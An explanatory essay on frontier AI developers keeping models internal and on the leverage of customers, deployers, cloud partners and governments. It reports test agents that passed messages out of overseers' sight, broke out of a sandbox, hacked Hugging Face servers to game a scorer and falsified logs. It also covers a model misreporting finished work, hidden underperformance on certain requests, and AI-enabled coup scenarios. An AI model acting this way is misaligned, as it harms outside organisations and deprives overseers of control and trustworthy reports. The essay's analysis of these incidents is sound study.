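# Internal-only use of frontier AI models and the leverage of customers, deployers and cloud partners

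## What internal-only use is and who stands outside it

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models usually use a new model internally before anyone else can buy it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all sell access to their models and employ researchers whose work those models can speed up. A developer that finishes a model better than any it sells can therefore sell it to everyone, offer it to a few selected organisations, or keep it for its own staff.

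In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff at both companies who doubt that their strongest models can ever be sold safely. The staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training stronger models. Neither company had announced a plan to do any of these.

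Other firms buy a developer's models, build products on them, or rent computers to the developer. Because they can take their money or computers elsewhere, they have some influence over how the developer behaves. If the developer keeps its best model internal and uses it to build the next one, it is unclear how much of that influence remains.

### Internal, external, limited

The usual starting point for definitions is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". It adapts the idea from the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, which contrasts internal deployment with external deployment to the public or to private customers. "System" here means the trained model plus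 what surrounds it, such as its standing instructions and the databases it can access, so a developer can run one model as several systems, with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for its own engineers.

External deployment means letting people outside the developer use a model, whether through a chat app, a cloud platform, or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. A limited release is an external deployment in which only selected organisations get the model, or buyers get a weaker version than the developer's staff use.

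Internal-only use means that a developer deploys a model internally and does not sell it for a long time, or ever. Nearly every model on the market was deployed internally first, so internal-only use differs in how long that period lasts and what the developer intends, and outsiders can seldom observe either. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. During that time, nobody outside could have known whether the company was preparing to release the model or meant to keep it. Safe Superintelligence is a clearer case, because it has announced that it will make one product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that whatever it builds on the way will very probably stay inside the company.

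The release lag is the calendar time between a model's first wide use inside the developer and its sale outside. The capability gap is the difference in ability, on a given day, between the best internal model and the best one outsiders can use. If models improve faster, the gap can widen even while the lag stays the same. The launch of a strong product doesn't show that the gap has closed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the second model was still months from release.

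### From training run to someone else's product

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026, are a convenient example because the company documented most stages of their life cycle. The two share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but have different safeguards.

Outsiders were involved in developing the model from the start. Anthropic trained it on web pages, public and private datasets and text that other models had generated, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the launch. Website owners can block the company's crawler, and paid workers on data platforms compare outputs and try to provoke bad ones. Training also takes many specialised computers. A cloud partner rents this computing capacity to a developer, and often resells the developer's models and owns shares in the company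 as well.

Anthropic's researchers and engineers were the next to use the model, and they used it extensively in their daily work before the launch. The company later reviewed a sample of 886 of these uses for mistakes that a competent colleague would not make. In 41 of them the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact, in 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it was not, and in 9 it had worked around a block instead of stopping. One engineer had asked it to watch a change to production software, and it reported that the change was healthy while tens of thousands of errors accumulated under names it had not searched for. Internal deployment can therefore affect people who have no access to the model.

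Customers had no say at this stage. With an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic did the checking itself. It held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely from February 24, 2026, to make sure that it would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic had never held such a review before, and it both initiated this one and judged the result. In April it gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for cyber defence and did not put it on general sale.

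More outsiders got access to Mythos 5 for testing, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic gives outside evaluators different versions of a model, sometimes including one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. Some customers also get access before launch. The payments company Stripe tried Fable 5 on a codebase of 50 million lines and reported that the model made a change across all of it in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Early-access tests like this are small limited releases, though companies rarely call them that.

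The model then went on sale. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, sets the price at $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it produces. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Anyone who pays this to send requests from their own software is an API customer. The public version is Fable 5, in which separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about subjects such as hacking or biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected under 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same weights were therefore on general sale, in limited release and in internal use at the same time.

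Many buyers never deal with the developer directly. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 from launch through its model marketplace, Bedrock, and through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Outlook Respawn's *Claude Fable 5 Brings Mythos AI to Public Users* also lists Google's and Microsoft's clouds, along with products such as the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The firms behind those products are deployers, meaning organisations that use someone else's model in their own products or operations. A programmer who uses Copilot may have no contract with Anthropic. The roles also overlap, since Microsoft resells the model through its cloud and deploys it through GitHub, which it owns.

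Anthropic keeps control of its models when other companies resell them. It requires that all traffic to models of this class be kept for 30 days, whether customers use them directly or through another company's platform. When the successor Fable 5.1 launched in September, AWS (2026) told its customers that Anthropic's rules on data retention, safety review and access applied wherever the model was offered. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apologised for the disruption, and later restored access. Deployers with products built on these models could do little except wait or switch to another model.

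In return, each kind of outsider offers the developer something different. API customers pay the developer and, when they test a model on real work, provide evidence of what it can do. Deployers do the same and also reach users the developer would otherwise have to find itself. Anthropic has promised not to train new models on the traffic it retains under the 30-day rule, which limits the data they supply. Cloud partners provide computing capacity, a sales channel and often investment.

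### What the developer can do with the model itself

Unlike most products, a frontier model can help its maker build the next one, even if no customer ever uses it. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Apollo Research's web page for *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) shows this as a loop: a model deployed inside the company helps automate research, the research yields a better model, and the better model takes over as the automated researcher.

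How far the loop has progressed depends partly on the definition used. Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI research counts as automated if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 met neither condition. The model was not close to replacing senior researchers in particular, and the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR, an outside evaluator, tested the model and agreed. But Anthropic relied heavily on its staff's experience and on unpublished internal measures, so outsiders can check only part of its judgement.

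Selling access to a model exposes it to distillation, in which a rival trains another model on its outputs to copy part of its ability. Keeping the model internal avoids this risk because rivals can't get the outputs. Anthropic had already found large-scale attempts to distil its models, and it built Fable 5's classifiers to send suspected attempts to the weaker model. Another classifier covers work on frontier AI development, such as building the software for large training runs or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up other developers who may have weaker safeguards. Other classifiers keep buyers from using Fable 5 for hacking or for most work in biology and chemistry. Because the classifiers for distillation and AI development are meant to keep buyers from using its full abilities to build a competitor, a model on general sale can still be close to internal-only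 for frontier AI development.

### Leverage as dependence

Leverage is the ability to change what a developer does by giving or withholding something it needs. The idea goes back at least to the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group powerful without adding over whom. Power, in his account, belongs to a relation. One party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other can provide, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere, counting the cost of switching. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A. Emerson wrote this as a pair of equations:

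P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

In these equations, A can be a customer and B a developer. A small API customer has almost no power, because the developer has thousands of others and would hardly notice losing one. Customers have more power together, because the developer has nowhere else to sell, though it may be able to raise money from investors instead. A cloud partner that controls scarce chips can have a good deal of power by itself. Conversely, a deployer whose product works only with one developer's model is highly dependent on that developer, while a deployer that can switch to a rival's model is much less so. The equations indicate what to look for, but they can't be used to calculate anyone's leverage, because Emerson specified only the direction of these relationships and gave no units.

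In Emerson's theory, power that arises from one matter can be used in another. A firm that matters to a developer because of the money it pays could in principle use that position to demand something else, including a change in how the developer treats a model the firm will never use. The idea of customers as a check on internal deployment would make little sense without this feature of the theory.

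Dependence can also change without any move by the stronger party. Emerson listed four ways in which an unequal relation becomes more equal. The weaker party can want what the stronger party provides less, find it elsewhere, make the stronger party want more of what it offers in return, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition. A developer that feels exposed to its customers can use the first two by caring less about sales or replacing them with other funding. An internal model that speeds up research could bring about the first almost unnoticed, if the company came to value faster progress above this year's revenue. Its customers would then have lost leverage even though they were paying as much as before. Their best response in Emerson's scheme would be to act together.

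*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people use their leverage. Exit means leaving: the customer stops buying, and the firm learns from falling sales that something is wrong. Voice means staying and complaining, or bargaining for a change. Hirschman saw that the two interact, since a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, yet people who can leave easily often do so without complaining.

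A deployer unhappy with a model on sale can switch to another developer, or ask for better terms and say that it might switch. If the developer keeps a model for internal use, customers have no purchase of that model to cancel. They can stop buying the developer's other models, but this puts pressure on the developer only while it needs those sales. They can also complain, but they need to know what to complain about, and the International AI Safety Report observed in 2025 that the public knows very little about internal deployments.

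## What paying customers can make a developer do

Since 2025, customers have got Anthropic and OpenAI to change the price, restrictions and retirement dates of models. Anthropic has also cut off customers who wanted to keep buying. The outcome depended mostly on how much the developer stood to lose. All of these disputes were about models that outsiders could already use.

### Changes that customers won

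In June 2026, business customers objected to Anthropic's rule of keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help it look for misuse. Some had been using Claude under zero data retention, which meant Anthropic didn't store their prompts or the model's answers, and Anthropic told them the new rule applied to them too. A day after the launch, Microsoft was reportedly limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Other companies complained that the rule made it hard to use the model with sensitive information (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). These customers could put pressure on Anthropic without canceling a contract, by keeping their confidential work off its newest model.

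Anthropic's head of Americas, Kate Jensen, said the company spent hundreds of hours with customers on an alternative, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic announced the result, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with Fable 5.1 on September 1. Customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control, and Anthropic's systems still check it for misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

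Customers also objected to the classifiers that passed harmless requests to a weaker model. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among different developers' models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason. By the launch of Fable 5.1, the biology classifiers were interrupting harmless medical and elementary biology questions 85 per cent less often than in June. Programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, part of this second reduction comes from Anthropic now allowing buyers to use the model to find software vulnerabilities. The company also cut by 75 per cent the price of rereading text that the model has already processed,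 which lowers a typical bill by about a quarter.

Other restrictions stayed in place. Anthropic still diverts life-science research and the writing of software exploits to weaker models, and it made distillation harder.

Complaints were probably not the only cause of these changes. Anthropic had said in June that it was starting with cautious safeguards and would refine them. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to keep customers happy. One day before Reuters reported Anthropic's data retention plan, OpenAI announced a rival system that stores no customer data. Reuters' source said Anthropic had been working on the plan for months with more than 100 customers, including the software company Salesforce, so OpenAI's announcement can't have started the work. But it meant dissatisfied customers would soon have an alternative.

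A smaller dispute over Fable 5 lasted only about two days. Anthropic had disclosed in its system card that the model would, without telling the user, work less effectively on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Researchers and developers protested, and the company apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). The limits remained. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wrote that it would be much better to drop the whole category of refusals. The critics relied mainly on embarrassing the company, since many customers had no plans to train a frontier model and so no reason to stop buying.

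OpenAI gave way to a different group of customers in August 2025. When it launched GPT-5, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which upset many users. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post received 10,000 upvotes. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that users were also cancelling subscriptions. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, raised the limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode, and promised to show which model was answering.

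The reprieve lasted six months, until OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that the company had used their feedback to make newer models warmer and easier to customise. The protesters had won time and some influence over the next product, but no lasting right to the model they wanted. Once most users had moved on, OpenAI stood to lose little business if the rest left.

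### Customers that Anthropic could do without

Windsurf, a start-up that makes a coding tool, was a paying customer of Anthropic when news broke in 2025 that OpenAI planned to buy it for $3 billion. Anthropic soon cut almost all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models, giving it less than a week's notice. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

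Windsurf had little leverage as a paying customer because Anthropic had other ways to reach the same programmers. The American Bazaar reported that competing tools such as Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot appeared to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models on launch day, while Windsurf did not. Anthropic was also selling Claude Code. If computing capacity was as short as Kaplan said, cutting off Windsurf also freed capacity for other customers, so Anthropic lost less money than it would have if that capacity had gone unused.

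Anthropic restored Windsurf's access in July, after the OpenAI deal collapsed and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf. The change of owner affected Anthropic's decision more than Windsurf's offers to pay.

On August 1, 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety-related prompts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and noted that it had not cut off Anthropic in return. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. In practice, such testing is hard to separate from competitive use, because a company that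 tests a rival's model for safety also learns how its own compares.

The rule Anthropic relied on is common in the industry. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing models. OpenAI bars business customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's wording covers products as well as models, so more of its customers could become competitors as Anthropic enters new markets. Windsurf already competed with Claude Code before OpenAI showed any interest in the company.

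Other parts of Anthropic's standard terms favour the developer. A customer may leave at any time, but Anthropic may end the contract, or change its prices or terms, with 30 days' notice. It may suspend access sooner if it suspects a breach, sees a security risk, or finds that serving the customer has become much more expensive. The terms generally limit damages to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and the cost of finding a replacement. Customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate different terms, but the rest have little protection if Anthropic stops serving them.

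### A customer with the powers of a state

The US Department of Defense began using Claude in 2024. In early 2026 it wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either. It objected to relying on a supplier that might withdraw its model at any time because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Windsurf had raised a similar worry about sudden withdrawal a year earlier, but it had far less power to act on it.

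The Pentagon cut its use of Claude, as any dissatisfied customer could, but the government also used powers that no company has. President Trump ordered federal agencies to sever ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes how OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the Pentagon's move. Hegseth invoked a federal procurement law on March 3 as the basis for the label, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

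Anthropic sued. By April, after early rulings in two courts, it could not hold Pentagon contracts, and defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. MeriTalk reported that other federal agencies could still buy Claude and that contractors could use it in other work. In August, a federal judge in California found that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not use powers outside the disputed deal to punish the supplier for refusing. A month later, in the separate case in Washington, an appeals court upheld the designation with one judge dissenting, according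 to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The government could exclude Anthropic from a large market, yet it still had not settled the dispute after six months. An ordinary customer has much less leverage. The government had more effect on other customers when it acted as a regulator, because it could cut off everyone's access to a model, which no private buyer could do. In June it placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic did not restore global access until two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

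### What makes a threat to leave credible

A customer's threat to leave depends partly on its switching costs, meaning what it must spend to change suppliers, beyond the new supplier's price. A company that has built a product on one model may have to rewrite its instructions to the model, retest the product, and negotiate a new data agreement. Small technical details can matter too. To make distillation harder in Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. Anthropic expects this change to affect a small number of customers' custom integrations once it applies to everyone.

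Using several vendors lowers these costs because much of the work is already done. When Windsurf lost access to Claude, it could offer its users Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Windsurf's vice-president of product, Akshat Agarwal, later said that getting Claude back had been users' top request but usage had not dropped significantly, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025). That is the company's own account, and the outage was short. If the account is right, other suppliers kept Windsurf in business but gave it no power to change Anthropic's decision.

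Routing makes it easier for customers to move part of their spending away from a developer without ending a contract. A company like Perla's can send hard requests to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheaper model. AWS now offers routing within Bedrock as a way to save money, according to news items published with Kelly's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported that some companies were already reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models when Anthropic first filed to go public. It warned that this could make Anthropic's focus on business customers a disadvantage. However, the developer may see only a fall in traffic and have to guess which of its decisions caused it.

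Open-weight models are another alternative. Their makers publish the weights, so a customer can download a model and run it on computers it owns or rents, and nobody can switch it off remotely or change how it behaves. AWS has released one for coding, called Amazon Ergo. An open-weight model is useful in a negotiation if it does the customer's particular job well enough, even if it doesn't match the best commercial model.

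Even a very powerful customer has trouble leaving a developer when no other model can do the job adequately, as is the case for some jobs. In May 2026 the Trump administration was defending its designation of Anthropic in court while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos against cyber threats. A firm that uses a model to sort support emails can switch far more easily than one that needs the strongest available model to find security flaws. Customers therefore have the least leverage over models whose abilities are hardest to find elsewhere, and these may also be the most dangerous.

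### What customers use their leverage for

Customers mostly want a product that serves them better, at a lower price and with fewer restrictions. A check in the public interest, by contrast, would have to stop a developer from harming people who are not part of the sale, or from gaining power that nobody can control. Customers may support such a check, but they pay for a model for other reasons.

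Paying customers' interests sometimes coincide with the public's. A bank and its depositors both want a model that reports failures honestly. The protests over Fable 5's hidden limits and GPT-4o's removal got users more information about what they were using, which also helps outside researchers. Customers' interests diverge from the public's when a safeguard burdens the customer and mainly protects other people.

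Anthropic's data-retention rule was a safeguard of this kind. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that the rule was meant to catch new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what it should refuse, and attacks spread over many requests that may each look harmless alone. Customers with trade secrets or medical records had good reasons to object, but the possible victims of an attack took no part in the negotiations. Anthropic says that the new system is still state-of-the-art at preventing misuse. If so, customers pushed it to find a better design. But under that system the customer does any human review by default, which is weaker protection if the person misusing the model works for the customer.

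The same ambiguity applies to refusals. If a classifier stops blocking ordinary medical questions, patients gain and probably nobody loses. Letting more people search for software vulnerabilities helps defenders, but could also help attackers. A model's popularity is also a poor guide to whether it is good for its users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style, and a model that tells people what they want to hear can be bad for the same users who campaign to keep it.

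Developers don't always give customers what they want. Anthropic eased its safeguards in September, while OpenAI was warning that the safeguards on its coming Astra model might flag legitimate work and slow, pause or stop users' tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Some customers also reward restraint. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon, which was pressing for fewer limits, had a substitute within hours.

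Competition gives customers leverage, but it also puts a developer at a disadvantage if it is more careful than its rivals. Shortly before the Pentagon's decision, Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe. Its revised policy promises a delay only as long as the company believes it has a significant lead. If buyers could switch more easily, they would get better prices and service, but a developer might lose its lead sooner and no longer have a reason to delay such a model.

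### Models that customers can't buy

Even a customer that wanted to act in the public interest would be negotiating over a different model if the danger came from one the developer kept internal. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, apply to its API keys and other offerings. They set out what a customer may do with Fable 5.1 and when Anthropic can withdraw it, but they do not cover a model that Anthropic runs only for its own researchers.

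The dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits came closest to the question of internal use, because it was about who may use a strong model to build the next one. The Decoder reported that Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said Anthropic seemed to be saying "We are the only ones who have to do AI research". After the protest, outsiders could see when the limits affected them, but they gained no say in how Anthropic's own staff used the model for AI research.

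A customer could agree to keep buying the released model only if the developer let outside evaluators test each new model before staff used it widely. Emerson's theory allows for power over sales to carry over to internal use in this way. But the customer would risk the cost of switching suppliers over a demand that wouldn't improve the product it was buying. If the demand worked, its competitors would benefit just as much without taking that risk, so each company has a reason to let another make the demand.

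## What a public release tells and gives to outsiders

A public release can constrain a developer even if no customer threatens to leave. Users, journalists, rivals and governments learn what the model can do and how it fails. If outsiders get a model about as good as the developer's own, they can also use it for research, to defend their computers or to examine the developer's claims, and no small group has such a model to itself. Most of the information could reach outsiders without a sale. Access to the model is harder to share, because some people will misuse it.

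### What people learn when a model goes on sale

Much of what the public knows about a model comes out at launch. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it published its judgement that the model was still well below its human researchers at AI research, and said METR's outside tests supported this. It also rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its makers' intentions. It had previously rated that risk very low. Customers then try the model on problems the company didn't anticipate, and some publish what goes wrong.

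Stix and colleagues argue that companies test and improve their products before launch partly to protect their reputations, and so have less reason to take the same care with models that outsiders will never use. Staff may therefore discover an internal model's dangers only after something fails. Little public evidence was available in 2025, so Stix and colleagues presented this only as a plausible pattern.

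Acharya and Delaney call the strongest unreleased models a "hidden frontier". They worry that a rival state could steal one, or that a model could misbehave, because of sabotage or its own faults, and corrupt the models it helps to build. The public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see these dangers. Acharya and Delaney think a delay before release can serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to fix vulnerabilities before attackers can buy a comparable one, and they don't ask developers to release models sooner. They mainly ask the US government to require developers to disclose more about their best internal models, including how they use and protect them.

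The evaluator METR had made a related argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Developers' safety policies then focused on testing a model before its public release, much as carmakers crash-test a car before selling it. METR objected that this approach suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, whereas a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it in secret, and the model can pursue goals that nobody gave it. A test after months of internal use comes too late to prevent any of this.

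METR added that training is harder to undo than deployment. A developer can stop using a model or withdraw it from sale, which ends the risks of its use, but somebody can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them. METR still considered testing before release necessary. It also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to tell the public how they manage the risks of unreleased models. If METR is right, a release gives outsiders useful information, but only after some of the risks have begun.

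### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had done it during an internal test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Outsiders learned that the other existed because of the attack. OpenAI called it "an even more capable pre-release model", which made it sound like a coming product, but explained on July 28 that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release.

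In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each carry out a long series of actions on a computer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had left out safeguards it uses in its products.

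Before the attack, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how the flags had been obtained. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the program made no such check.

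The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people handling an outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and the next day OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face attack. Even after OpenAI's admission, neither company had published the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

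The blogger Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that outsiders were lucky to hear about the incident, partly because OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose it once Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI's alert suggests that the company would have found the activity anyway, but nobody can tell whether it would have told the public.

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Anthropic found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and hacked three organisations, as early as April. Meta reported a similar case. One victim's decision to publish therefore led to the release of information about three developers.

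GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack shows how little a release can reveal. Customers could already use the model, and evaluations had suggested that it was particularly prone to cheating on tasks, but customers would have had little chance of seeing it attack a company's servers. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test.

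Relying on victims to reveal what internal models do would be risky. The agents also researched ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. A more capable model might leave less evidence. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

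### Learning about a model without buying it

Critics of the information argument point out that a closed API shows only what goes into a model and what comes out, not how the developer trained the model or what staff use it for. OpenAI's investigation supports this objection because it uncovered behaviour that no customer could have discovered by using a product. The company searched its training records and found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

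Outside auditors can learn such things if a developer gives them access. For a study of the risks from AI agents inside developers, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Of these, an API customer can only run the models, and only those on sale.

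Developers can also publish information about models they don't sell. Anthropic released a long set of test results for Mythos Preview. In August 2026 its risk report described "Model 2", an unreleased model that staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Outsiders would probably not have known about Model 2 without that report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release the model.

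These examples show that audits and published reports can replace most of what a release reveals, and can add facts about training and internal use that a release would never provide. This objection therefore largely succeeds, but the developer usually decides what the auditors see. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates that METR and Redwood could cover, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days on site and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than any customer gets, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

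Anthropic redacts its risk reports to avoid helping people misuse its models and to protect commercial secrets, though it gives some outside reviewers the redacted text and asks them whether the redactions were appropriate. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to July 15. Hugging Face announced the attack the next day. Government testing doesn't necessarily inform the public either. The White House has a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but is not publishing it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*.

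Once a model is released, outsiders can test it without an invitation. The developer can ban a customer, but it can't choose in advance which customers will find something embarrassing, or edit what they write. This independence is the best remaining reason to value a release as a source of information, though it would matter much less if the law gave auditors a right of access.

### Tools that outsiders can use

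After the break-in, Hugging Face needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The attacking models had no such restrictions. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

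The incident supports the case for giving outsiders comparable tools, but it also shows that putting a model on sale may not be enough. Fable 5 is another example. Anthropic says that, because of its classifiers, Fable 5 performs only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so a company that buys it to defend its network doesn't get the abilities that Anthropic's own staff could use.

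The worry about exclusive access goes beyond computer security. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought set out the fullest version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who want to seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do much of this work instead. It could also surpass human experts at things that would help a coup, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.
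3. Only a few projects are likely to build such AI, and one of them could get far ahead of the others if AI takes over AI research.
4. The leaders of that project could keep the best systems for themselves. They could justify this, in words that the LessWrong post *The coup that arrived early* quotes from the Forethought report, "on security or productivity grounds".
5. A small group could then use abilities that nobody else could match, and other people would have little means of stopping it.

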